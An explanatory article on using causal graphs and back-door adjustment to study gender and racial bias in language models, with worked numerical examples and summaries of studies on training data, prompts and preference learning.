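# Causal graphs for bias in language models: back-door adjustment and unrecorded confounders

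## What is a causal graph, and which causal questions can be asked about a language model?

A causal graph is a diagram of which variables cause which. Each variable is a point, or node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effect. The textbook chapter *Directed Acyclic Graphs* recounts how the geneticist Sewall Wright drew such diagrams in the early twentieth century and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later built a general theory of causal inference around them. Researchers mostly use the graphs to work out when non-experimental data, such as text, can reveal an effect. A language model trained on text may treat nurses as women and engineers as men, and the cause could be the labour market, the choice of text, the training or the wording of the question.

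### Language models and bias

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words. Its developers train it to predict hidden words or the next word in a large body of text, the corpus. After each prediction, a training algorithm adjusts the program's numerical parameters, the weights, to make the actual word slightly more probable. For next-word prediction, training looks for weights θ that maximize the sum of log p_θ(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}) over all positions t in the corpus. This objective doesn't distinguish facts from habits of writing. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does, weights that give "she" the higher probability score better. Developers then train chatbots further by showing them how to follow instructions and rewarding the answers they prefer. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes both stages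 for OpenAI's models.

A model is biased, in the sense used here, if its output depends systematically on a variable, such as gender, in a way that the user's purpose does not justify. Some dependence is justified, since a woman and a man with the same symptoms may need different tests. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore measure only how sensitive a model is to such a variable, not whether the sensitivity is appropriate. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, choose questions that leave no legitimate reason for the answer to vary with race or gender. For example, they ask what starting salary to request for a job, and they specify the job title, city, education and experience.

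The word "systematic" excludes chance. Chatbots give varying answers even to identical messages, and Eloundou and colleagues work through what follows. Suppose a chatbot suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, to everyone. In a quarter of random pairs of answers, the woman gets education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter the reverse happens. The difference between the two rates is zero, and so is the bias. (Statisticians also call a systematic error in an estimate a bias. Compound terms such as "selection bias" keep that older sense.)

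### Nodes, paths and junctions

A causal graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Its arrows have a direction, and no path along them leads back to where it started. To represent feedback, the graph therefore needs separate nodes for separate times. For example, text that a model writes this year can enter next year's corpus, so the graph needs a node for each year's corpus.

A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two nodes without passing through a node twice, whichever way the arrows point. If every arrow points from X towards Y, the path is directed and carries a causal effect of X on Y. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (2022), which examines how models solve arithmetic word problems, separates the total effect of X on Y, along all directed paths, from the direct effect, along the single arrow X → Y. A path with a reversed arrow carries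 no effect of X on Y, but it can still make X and Y associated in the data, depending on how the arrows meet at the nodes along it.

In a chain, X → M → Y, X affects Y through the middle variable M. For example, a user's dialect affects the wording of a request, and the wording affects a chatbot's answer. Dialect and answer are therefore associated across users, but not among requests with exactly the same wording, provided that dialect reaches the chatbot by no other route.

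A fork has a common cause in the middle, X ← C → Y. For example, war memoirs mention many colonels and many men, while romance novels mention fewer of both. In a corpus that mixes the two genres, "colonel" and "he" will appear on the same page more often than they would by chance, even if mentioning a colonel doesn't affect the pronouns within either genre. Comparing war memoirs only with other war memoirs removes the association.

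In a collider, X → K ← Y, two variables both affect a third. For example, a web page might enter a corpus if it is either carefully edited or widely linked, two qualities we can assume are unrelated across the web as a whole. They are related inside the corpus, because a page there that is not widely linked must have been carefully edited. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases that share a value of it, as a user of this corpus does with inclusion. Conditioning on the middle variable removes an association at a chain or a fork and can create one at a collider.

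These facts combine into a rule for paths of any length, known as d-separation. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains

- a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or
- a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants (the variables that arrows lead to from it) is in Z.

A path is open if Z does not block it. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution the graph can generate. If any path is open, X and Y will normally be associated given Z, although influences along different paths can cancel exactly.

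A small graph shows the rule at work. Genre affects both the professions that a page mentions and its pronouns, and a filter keeps only pages that mention a profession or contain a personal pronoun:

```
Profession  ←  Genre  →  Pronoun
Profession  →  Kept   ←  Pronoun
```

Across all pages, the path through genre is open and the path through the filter is blocked, so professions and pronouns are associated. Conditioning on genre blocks the first path, and the association disappears. It returns if the analyst has only the kept pages, because inclusion, the collider, is now in the conditioning set Z. Anyone who studies a finished corpus conditions on inclusion, even unintentionally. Conditioning on a label that the curators attach only to kept pages would also open this path, because the label is a descendant of the collider.

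### Seeing a value and setting it

The fork also shows why observation and intervention can give different answers. If a page contains "colonel", it is more likely to come from a war memoir, and therefore more likely to contain "he". Inserting "colonel" into a page chosen at random doesn't change the page's genre, so it doesn't affect the pronouns. In Pearl's notation, P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y after someone sets X to x. In the example, P(he | colonel) is larger than P(he), while P(he | do(colonel)) equals P(he).

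Formally, a causal graph splits the joint distribution into one factor for each variable given its direct causes, its parents in the graph:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Setting a variable X, written do(X), deletes X's own factor from the joint distribution and leaves the other factors unchanged. In the graph, it deletes every arrow into X and keeps the arrows out of X. This removes any association that came through X's causes.

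A confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause X and the outcome Y, like genre in this example. It creates a back-door path, which is a path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. If no back-door path is open, Y has the same distribution whether we observe X = x or set X to x, so P(Y | X = x) = P(Y | do(X = x)), and a plain comparison gives the effect. The back-door criterion specifies which variables an analyst may condition on to close any open back-door path.

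All of this depends on the graph being right. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out a direct effect, while an arrow allows an effect of any size, including none. *Directed Acyclic Graphs* therefore treats each missing arrow as an assumption that needs to be defended with theory, earlier studies or knowledge of the setting. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) drew the graph in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* by hand, in several rounds, until they agreed on it.

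Data can refute some claims that an arrow is absent. If dialect affects a chatbot's answer only through wording, then dialect and answer must be independent among identically worded requests, and a dependence there would show that an arrow is missing. Many other absences can't be tested this way. If an analyst has only counts of "colonel" and "he", those counts fit both a graph in which one word influences the other and a graph in which an unrecorded genre influences both words. A larger corpus makes the counts more precise without favouring either graph. Recording a third variable doesn't always help, because X → M → Y, X ← M ← Y and X ← M → Y all imply the same single independence, that of X and Y given M.

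### From the world to the output

Elazar and colleagues' graph runs the whole way from facts to predictions. Facts about the world, such as that Paris is the capital of France, combine with ways of phrasing them to produce sentences. The sentences make up a dataset, the dataset trains a model, and the model completes a sentence with a gap in it. With most of the detail removed, the graph is

```
World  →  Corpus  →  Weights  →  Output  ←  Prompt
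```

where the prompt is the text that someone gives the model. "What causes the bias?" can refer to several parts of this line, and a method that answers the question for one part may be useless for another.

The corpus question is about what causes what in the world and in the text, before any model exists. One might ask whether writing about a nurse rather than an engineer leads authors to write "she", given who does those jobs, or whether the two words merely belong to the same genres:

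```
Profession  →  Pronoun
Profession  ←  Genre  →  Pronoun
```

The intervention here would have the same writers, working in the same genres, describe someone in a different job. Nobody can run that experiment on existing text, so the analyst has to rely on the observed corpus and on assumptions about how it arose. Querying a trained model doesn't solve this problem, because the model's probabilities summarise associations in its corpus, and a strong link between "nurse" and "she" in the output is compatible with either line of the graph.

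### The training question

The training question asks how a model would differ if its training data had differed in some respect:

```
Property of the corpus  →  Weights  →  Output on fixed prompts
Property of the corpus  ←  World  →  Other text in the corpus  →  Weights
```

The second line is the back-door path. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago". Elazar and colleagues raise the possibility that it picks the place that occurs most often with the name and ignores the word "born". A correlation between such counts and the model's predictions across many facts would not establish this, because the events that raise a count also produce other sentences from which the model could have learned its answer.

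The direct remedy is to edit the corpus and train again, which carries out do(property). *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a set of models with fully documented training data, repeated parts of the training with altered pronoun frequencies. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a general procedure and applied it to the one-billion and seven-billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, an openly published model. Each test sentence had two professions and a pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and the model had to pick the profession that the pronoun referred to. The researchers measured bias as the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped pairings. For professions where a partly trained model showed the gap, they changed the stereotyped pronouns to the other gender in every document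 that mentioned the profession, then repeated a short stretch of training, 500 steps for the smaller version and 150 for the larger. The gap shrank in both versions, for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions.

This is good evidence that the edit had an effect, because it was the only intended difference between the original and the repeated training. But the edit changed pronouns anywhere in a document, whether or not they referred to the worker, so the effect can only be attributed to all the pronouns in such documents together. Repeated runs on identical data also produced slightly different models, which the researchers attribute to the way training is spread over many processors, so they averaged over three runs. Finding that one property has an effect also doesn't rule out other causes. When the same team removed documents in which the two halves of a fact occurred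 together, accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer.

In 2022 Elazar and colleagues considered retraining large models highly impractical, so they estimated the effects from existing data by conditioning on the variables their graph identified as confounders. They found that co-occurrence counts influenced the predictions of the 32 models they examined. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that wherever the graph has no arrow between two variables, neither directly affects the other. A retraining experiment depends on much weaker assumptions, because the experimenter's edit replaces whatever caused the property in the original corpus. However, a short period of retraining only shows the effect on a model whose training is incomplete, and later stages can shrink that effect. Eloundou and colleagues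 compared four OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred answers, and found harmful gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards.

### The prompt question

The prompt question takes the weights as they are and asks how the output changes with the prompt. If a tester writes the whole prompt, the graph is very small:

```
Tester's choice  →  Prompt  →  Output  ←  Random draw
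```

The output is a function of the weights θ, the prompt p and a random draw ε that selects among possible words. A back-door path from prompt to output would have to begin with an arrow into the prompt. The only such arrow comes from the tester's choice, which affects the output only through the prompt, because the model receives nothing else from the tester. The random draw is independent of the prompt, and the weights are the same in every trial. There is no back-door path, so P(output | do(p)) = P(output | p), and the tester can estimate this distribution by running the prompt many times.

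The world shapes both the tester and the model. For example, a tester may copy a question from a website that was also part of the corpus, which gives the path Prompt ← Tester's choice ← Website → Corpus → Weights → Output. The weights are in the middle of a chain on this path, so holding them fixed during the test blocks it. The shared website may explain why the model answers correctly, but it cannot create a false difference between two prompts. *Causal Prompting* (2024) includes an unobserved common cause of prompt and answer in its graph, but when the weights are fixed and the whole input is observed, such a cause can affect the answer only through the prompt.

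"The whole prompt" has to include everything the model receives. Commercial chatbots add instructions from the provider and sometimes stored facts about the user. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of a user's chats. A provider may also replace the model between two tests, which changes the weights. In longer conversations, a user's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply, so Eloundou and colleagues replayed only opening messages.

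In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and offered it 40 grocery products at eleven prices each, from zero to twice the normal price. The simulated demand curve rose and then fell, while 991 human respondents produced an ordinary falling curve. In a companion test, the model filled in a higher price for the shopper's previous purchase when the stated price was higher. Gui and Toubia call this confounding, which seems to contradict the argument, but they want to know how people would behave if a shop set the price, and the last price a person paid is settled before the experiment begins. In the model, the assumed history follows from the stated price, so it lies on a chain from prompt to output and is part of the prompt's total effect. The experiment therefore measured the effect of the words on the model without confounding.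 It did not accurately measure how shoppers behave, partly because "the price is $4" can mean that someone set the price at $4 or that it happens to be $4. Telling the model that the price was random brought its predictions closer to the human answers for every model tested.

### One attribute of a prompt

Knowing the effect of a whole prompt is rarely enough. Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, observe that a prompt trivially affects whether the output is about sports, and that the useful claims concern particular sets of prompts. Single tokens, the word fragments that models process, seldom carry the meaning that a causal question needs. For bias the relevant set might be all prompts that contain a woman's name. Confounding returns as soon as the prompts in that set come from real users:

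```
Name  →  Output
Name  ←  User's background  →  Topic and style  →  Output
```

An example with invented figures shows how large the error can be. Suppose a chatbot gives a detailed answer to 80% of formally worded requests and 40% of casual ones, whatever the user's name. Three quarters of the requests from users named Anna are formal, compared with one quarter of those from users named Ben. Anna then gets a detailed answer 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70% of the time, and Ben gets one 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50% of the time. There is a 20-point gap in the logs even though the name has no effect on the chatbot's answers.

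In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) name the two quantities for texts that affect human readers. The outcome Y(a, w) depends on whether a text has some attribute (a = 1 if it does, 0 if not) and on its remaining wording w. The isolated effect is the average of Y(1, w) − Y(0, w), with w drawn from the same distribution in both terms. For the natural effect, w follows the distribution that actually accompanies each value of a. Humorous film scripts, for instance, also tend to be more optimistic, so the natural effect of humour includes some of the effect of that optimism. For Anna and Ben, the natural effect is 20 points and the isolated effect is zero. *CausaLM* (2020) makes a related distinction for text classifiers. It uses one graph for text as people produce it, where several concepts occur together, and another for text that a researcher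 manipulates directly.

Changing the name and leaving the rest alone cuts the arrow from the user's background to the name. An early example of this kind of change, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), uses the prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compares the probabilities of two continuations, "was screaming" and "was caring". Replacing "she" with "he" changes their ratio, and the total effect is the new ratio divided by the old one, minus one. Eloundou and colleagues made a similar change on a large scale by replaying real ChatGPT messages under names typical of different groups. A language model used as a judge flagged harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs on random English prompts, though the rate for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. These rates measure only the effect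 of the name. Groups also differ in what they write about and how, and a name swap holds those differences constant, so it could find nothing even if one group received worse answers because of its writing style.

If a tester swaps one gendered word in a prompt and the output distribution reliably changes, the swap caused the change. But gender may not be the reason, because the swap is, in causal terms, a compound treatment that changes both the attribute and the words that express it. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Harmlessly rewording a single sentence changed its answer in 14.1%. These similar rates do not prove that gender has no effect, since a gender swap might push answers consistently in one direction while rewording pushes them in all directions. Yang and colleagues therefore also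 tested for direction, and they found a clear gender bias when a model had to sort short biographies by occupation.

The measured effect of race can depend on how the prompt signals it. Tonneau and colleagues signalled the same groups through names, dialect, earlier conversation or an outright statement, in 14.8 million prompts to three models. Under a single type of signal, the shifts in the models' answers for Black and White users were nearly identical (a correlation of about 0.98), whereas the shifts for the same group under different types of signal had a correlation of only about 0.66. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave racial gaps in opposite directions. Names don't isolate race, because a name can convey ancestry and class together, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out. *Do Large Language Models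 Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned name comparisons held up after correction for multiple testing. In the same replication, switching between rating and ranking the applicants produced effects comparable to the demographic ones.

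## When does back-door adjustment recover a causal effect?

When nobody can intervene, as with text that already exists, an analyst has to pick some variables, compare cases that agree on them, and calculate what an intervention would have produced. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, set out a test for this choice that needs only the graph. A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if

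- no variable in Z is a descendant of X, and
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

A set that passes is an adjustment set. The effect is then identified, which means that the assumed graph and the observed distribution leave only one possible value for it. The back-door adjustment formula gives that value:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

To apply back-door adjustment, the analyst finds how often the outcome y occurs among cases with X = x in each group z. The analyst then averages these rates, weighting each group by its share of the whole population.

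### Deriving the formula

Each condition of the criterion justifies one step. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

Setting X can change only the descendants of X. Z contains none of them, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z). Z also blocks every back-door path from X to Y, so within a group where Z = z, Y has the same distribution whether we observe X = x or set it, and P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z). Substituting both results into P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)) gives the adjustment formula.

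A plain comparison uses P(y | x) instead, which expands to

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

The two expressions differ only in their weights. The unadjusted expression weights each group by its share among the cases with X = x, so comparing two values of X also means comparing two different mixtures of groups. The expressions agree when X and Z are independent, as they are if an experimenter assigns X at random.

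The analyst rarely needs every variable in the graph. Pearl notes in *Causal inference in statistics* that adjusting for the direct causes of X is always enough if the data contain all of them. Other sufficient sets may be easier to record. *Directed Acyclic Graphs* includes a simulation in which college education raises earnings by 2 units. Personal background and parental education also influence who goes to college, but every back-door path to earnings runs through family income. Among 10,000 simulated people, the unadjusted estimate was 2.76, and adjusting for family income alone brought it to 1.995.

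The criterion concerns bias and does not guarantee precision. In another simulation in the same chapter, several adjustment sets gave estimates centred on the true effect of 1,000. Over 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of the estimates was 22.4 with one valid set and 0.1 with another, which included two direct causes of the outcome.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether writers use leadership words, such as "decisive", less often when their subject is a woman. An invented corpus contains 500 business texts and 500 texts from family pages, each with one main subject. Women are the subject of 20% of the business texts and 80% of the family texts, and genre also affects the vocabulary:

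```
Gender of subject  →  Leadership words
Gender of subject  ←  Genre  →  Leadership words
```

| Genre | Texts about women | …with leadership words | Texts about men | …with leadership words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 100 | 50 (50%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| Family | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Both | 500 | 90 (18%) | 500 | 260 (52%) |

The raw gap is 34 percentage points. It comes from weighting the genres by P(genre | gender):

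- women: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%
- men: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

Genre blocks the only back-door path and is not a descendant of gender, so it is an adjustment set. Each genre makes up half of the corpus, which gives

- women: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%
- men: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

The effect of the subject's gender is therefore 10 points. The other 24 points arise because most texts about women are family texts, where leadership words are rare whoever the subject is. A curator could remove those 24 points by resampling the corpus until women are the subject of half the texts in each genre, but removing the remaining 10 would require changing how people write.

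The adjusted effect applies to a particular population. Here the gap is 10 points in both genres, so any mixture gives the same result. If the gap were 10 points in business texts and 2 in family texts, the adjusted effect would be 6 points in this corpus and 9.2 in a corpus with 90% business texts. Applying an effect to another corpus requires recalculating the genre weights and assuming that the gap within each genre stays the same.

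### When the control is a mediator

The calculation assumed that genre comes first and influences whom the texts are about. Editors might work the other way round, and send a profile of a company director to the family page because the director is a woman. In that case genre is a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome:

```
Gender of subject  →  Leadership words
Gender of subject  →  Genre  →  Leadership words
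```

Now there is no back-door path, and the total effect of gender is the raw gap of 34 points. Adjusting for genre would still give 10 points, but this is only the direct effect. It leaves out the editors' sorting, which accounts for most of the bias. Both graphs fit the table equally well, so to choose between them the analyst has to find out how texts reach their pages.

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) call this mistake overcontrol bias in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, and the first condition of the criterion prevents it. The mistake can also happen indirectly. The advertisements beside a text depend on the section it appears in, so adjusting for them partly adjusts for genre and removes part of the effect. The condition is stricter than necessary, since Cinelli and colleagues also show graphs in which adjusting for a descendant of X does no harm, but an analyst who follows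 it never blocks a path that carries the effect.

Holding a mediator fixed is reasonable if the question is about the direct effect, but the total effect can be much larger. *Directed Acyclic Graphs* simulates pay discrimination in which employers pay women 1 unit less for the same job and also place them in worse jobs, which costs them another 2 units. A regression of pay on gender alone gave −3.07. Adding occupation and ability gave −0.99, which is correct for pay within a job but misses two thirds of the whole effect of discrimination. The regression has to include ability because it influences both occupation and pay. If ability had been unrecorded, adjusting for occupation would have given a wrong answer even for the direct effect.

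### Overlap

The formula contains P(y | x, z) for every group z, so it requires overlap, or positivity: every value of X must occur in every group, that is, P(x | z) > 0 wherever P(z) > 0. If all 500 business texts were about men, the data would not show which words writers use for women in business texts, and half of the sum for women would be missing, even with a larger sample of the same kind.

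Thin overlap also makes adjustment unreliable. If women were the subject of 1% of the business texts, five texts would determine half of the adjusted figure for women. One more or one fewer leadership word among those five would change that figure by 10 points.

Overlap is harder to achieve when adjusting for a whole text. An analyst who doesn't know which features of the text are confounders may want to do this, since the text presumably reflects all of them. But if the supposed cause is itself a property of the text, such as a polite tone, the text determines whether the property is present. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) points out that the probability of the property given the text is then always 0 or 1, so no two texts with the same wording differ in tone. The paper proposes first compressing each text into a representation that keeps the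 information about confounders and discards enough of the rest to restore overlap, then using that representation to estimate the effect.

The same dilemma arises in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), which considers texts that a language model generates while researchers steer it to express a concept more or less strongly. Steering may also change other parts of the text, so the difference in mean outcomes is generally biased. Adjusting for an embedding of the full text, a list of numbers that represents its content, would remove this confounding. But it would also hold the concept's strength constant, so the effect would no longer be identified. The difference in means is unbiased if the rest of the text has the same distribution at both strengths.

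Irrelevant words can make a failure of overlap look more serious than it is. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) considers a cause outside the text, such as a treatment, whose confounders appear in the text among many irrelevant words. A statistical model that uses every word may predict the treatment almost perfectly, even though the relevant words alone leave it uncertain. The effect is then still identified, but the estimate becomes unstable, and selecting a small set of relevant words can help. If the relevant words determine the treatment, no selection of words will recover the effect.

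### Training data and factual predictions

In 2022 Elazar and colleagues used the formula to test their suspicion that a model names whichever object most often accompanies a subject in the corpus, as with Chicago and Barack Obama. The relevant part of their graph, simplified, is

```
Object is the top companion  →  Model names it
Object is the top companion  ←  Co-occurrence count  →  Corpus  →  Weights  →  Model names it
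```

The researchers took facts from a knowledge base and counted how many sentences in English Wikipedia and a collection of books mentioned each subject together with each object. This count is the adjustment variable. They then matched cases by comparing the most frequent object with the next most frequent one for every subject and sentence pattern. They also wrote 194 patterns that change the meaning of the original patterns but take the same type of answer, because a model that follows the counts will give the same answer despite the change. In one of their examples, a model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

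Being the top companion made BERT-base 18.5 percentage points more likely to name an object, and BERT-large 19.8 points more likely. Both were widely used models of the time that fill gaps in sentences. The effect was 5.8 points for RoBERTa, a related model that the researchers retrained on the same corpus. Being the object that most often accompanied the sentence pattern had a larger effect on RoBERTa (16.6 points) than on BERT-base (12.4). Whether the exact sentence appeared in the corpus mattered less, with an effect of 3.0 points for BERT-base and 5.4 for RoBERTa. Each of these estimates required its own adjustment set, which for the exact sentence consisted of the pattern, the fact and the co-occurrence count.

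Two controls support the main result. The top-companion effect was at most half a point both for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing from the corpus, and for a hypothetical model that always answers correctly. The average effect combines very different results for different types of fact. Across 25 versions of BERT, the mean effect was almost zero for people's occupations and nearly 58 points for the manufacturers of products.

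The researchers adjusted coarsely, sorting the counts into five bins, partly because exact counts were too sparse. The top bin has no upper limit, so it includes both Paris with France, which occur together in 31,535 sentences, and Paris with Germany, which occur together in 3,042. The comparison therefore still mixes the effect of being the most frequent companion with the effect of being ten times as frequent. This matters little for the general claim that co-occurrence influences predictions, but it affects how to interpret the 18.5 points.

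A more serious weakness is the assumption that the data include every common cause, which Elazar and colleagues call untestable and the "Achilles heel" of most non-experimental studies. An object's overall fame could be an unrecorded common cause. A famous country will be the object that appears most often with many subjects, and a model that doesn't know the answer is also likely to guess it. Elazar and colleagues left for future work the calculation of how strong such a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Nadkarni and colleagues' later experiments, which removed co-occurrences from the corpus, make the general conclusion more credible but don't confirm the size of the effects in the older models.

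### Comparing models with prompts

The choice of test questions can favour one model over another. *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) examines the practice of measuring a model's factual knowledge by having it complete sentences. BERT-large correctly named the languages people speak in 3.9% of cases with one prompt and in 65.4% with another prompt that meant the same thing. It gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." and Chicago as the capital of "America".

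In their graph, three back-door paths connect the choice of model with its score:

```
Model  ←  Corpus  ←  Language habits  →  Prompt wording  →  Score
Model  ←  Corpus  ←  Language habits  →  Names used  →  Score
Model  ←  Corpus  ←  Corpus source  →  Test facts  →  Names used  →  Score
```

Nobody can observe the language habits or the full distribution from which a corpus comes, but an adjustment set doesn't have to contain the common causes themselves. Adjusting for prompt wording and the names used in the test blocks all three paths, and the tester has a record of both. Cao and colleagues therefore averaged each model's score over several wordings and names, weighting every combination equally.

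They tested the procedure by ranking eight models on each of 1,000 random selections of 20 relations, such as birthplace or capital. The most common ranking of all eight models appeared in 5.5% of the selections when the wording and name were chosen at random each time, in 25.5% with the test's standard wording, and in 68.5% after adjustment.

These figures measure stability, and averaging over several prompts would make a ranking more stable even if the graph were wrong. The improvement can also be explained more simply. If every model answers every prompt, the choice of model is independent of the prompt, so P(prompt, names | model) = P(prompt, names), and the adjustment formula reduces to a plain average. The benefit then comes from using a wider range of prompts, and the most important assumption is that all prompts matter equally. Under this assumption, a model that handles unusual phrasings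 well will rank higher than it would if prompts were weighted by how often people use them. Tonneau and colleagues' 2026 results for different signals of race show that the underlying sensitivity remains.

Even after averaging over prompts, the tester has to decide what "model" means in the third path. Cao and colleagues further trained BERT-large and GPT-2 medium, which have the same number of layers, on the same Wikipedia sentences supporting the test facts, and the gap between them fell from 16.5 points to 9.4. A tester comparing the factual knowledge of finished models doesn't need to adjust for training on Wikipedia, because that training is part of the comparison. To compare how well the designs learn, the tester needs to train them on the same text, because the corpus is a confounder that remains in the weights under every prompt.

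### Learning from votes and clicks

Developers can also train a language model on records of how people responded to earlier texts. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) argued that such a model should learn which texts cause the preferred response, because confounded records can teach it the wrong relationship. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, tested how this happens using answers from Academia Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers. Answers posted on Mondays score higher than those posted on Fridays. Monday's questions also score higher and attract more views, so having more visitors is a likelier explanation than better writing.

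Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, which created a phrase that depends on the day but says nothing about quality:

```
"Happy Monday!"  ←  Day  →  Votes
```

After learning to imitate the answers, a small language model produced "Happy" in 13.7% of its own answers, close to the one in seven expected from the days of the week. Further training taught it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, and the share rose to 21.2%. The imbalance behind this increase was small. In pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer scored higher 958 times and lower 887 times.

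Confounded records can still be useful. The news site Upworthy had run randomized tests of its headlines, so Loghmani could check predictions against known effects. A model trained on the randomized comparisons had a probability of about 0.82 of ranking a randomly chosen better headline above a randomly chosen worse one. The probability was 0.74 for a model trained on isolated headlines and their click rates, and guessing would give 0.5. Confounding may explain only part of the difference, since the second model was trained on about 26% as many headlines.

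Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, assumes that the response is a sum:

response = g(text, other features) + h(confounders) + noise

The method estimates h, subtracts it from the response and trains the language model on the remainder. Unlike this method, back-door adjustment allows the effect of a text to differ between groups. The experiments estimated h using an instrumental variable, which shifts the confounder and has no other connection with the response.

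A simulation with sports headlines tested the correction. The response was the headline's sentiment (how positive it sounds) plus 0.1 times the popularity of its topic, plus noise. In the harder version, popularity fell by 10.5 for each unit increase in sentiment, so the response fell by 0.05 overall. Training on the raw response produced headlines with an average sentiment of 0.49, barely above the 0.48 from a model that only imitated existing headlines. Supplying popularity as an extra input raised the average to 0.52 at best, while DeconfoundLM reached 0.85. The extra input probably helped so little because overlap was poor. Among headlines with the same popularity and teams from the same region, sentiment typically varied by less than 0.1, which left little variation from which to learn its separate effect.

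But the simulation computed popularity from the headline itself, using its sentiment and the teams it named. Taken literally, the equations describe this graph:

```
Headline  →  Response
Headline  →  Popularity  →  Response
```

Popularity is a mediator in the simulation. The total effect of a more positive headline is to lower the response slightly, while DeconfoundLM recovers the direct effect of sentiment. In the story that motivates the simulation, however, a sad event attracts readers and also leads editors to write gloomy headlines, so the event is a common cause. Subtracting popularity is appropriate in that story because a more cheerful headline would not change the event. A company with real click records would have to know which of the two graphs applies. It would also have to accept Loghmani's assumptions that the parts of the response add up and that the remaining noise is unrelated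 to the recorded variables.

### Adjustment for a robust classifier

The same formula appears in work that doesn't estimate an effect. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to recognize clinical notes that document drug abuse. The notes came from the University of Washington's medical centre and from MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records. Of the 2,528 Washington notes, 41.1% documented drug abuse, compared with 19.8% of the 1,877 MIMIC notes. A classifier can exploit this difference by predicting drug abuse whenever it recognizes the style of Washington's notes.

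```
Words in the note  →  Predicted label
Words in the note  ←  Institution  →  Predicted label
```

Ding and colleagues call this kind of graph "non-causal". A patient's history influences what the doctor writes, but editing the note would not change the history. So P(label | do(words)) is not an effect that a doctor or researcher wants to know. The aim is a classifier that keeps working when drug abuse becomes more or less common in one institution's notes.

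Following a method by Landeiro and Culotta, the researchers added the institution as an input to a logistic regression classifier. The institution can then account for the difference in base rates, so the classifier can rely less on stylistic words to do so. For a new note, the classifier calculates one prediction as if the note came from Washington and another as if it came from MIMIC, then averages the two, weighted by each institution's share of the training data. This is the adjustment formula with the words as x and the institution as z.

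The training sets contained 2,000 notes, with drug abuse in 50% of those from Washington and 20% of those from MIMIC. The researchers varied the mixture across 1,287 settings, each with 500 test notes. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every positive note above every negative one. When MIMIC's share of the positive notes rose sharply, adjustment improved the score by 0.02 to 0.04 for a classifier that used individual words and by 0.04 to 0.06 for one that used sentence embeddings. When Washington's share rose instead, adjustment lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.02. This loss makes sense because the stylistic shortcut had become more reliable and the adjusted classifier relied on it less.

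A loss of this kind would not matter to someone estimating an effect, because if the graph is right, the adjusted estimate is correct whether or not it improves predictions. But a robust classifier has to predict well on the data it will be used on, and adjustment helps with that only if the shift goes in a direction that makes the shortcut fail. The evidence also depends on the relationship between words and drug abuse within each institution staying the same while the proportions change. The design guaranteed this by drawing all the test sets from the same pool of notes. A new hospital, or new rules for writing notes, could change that relationship.

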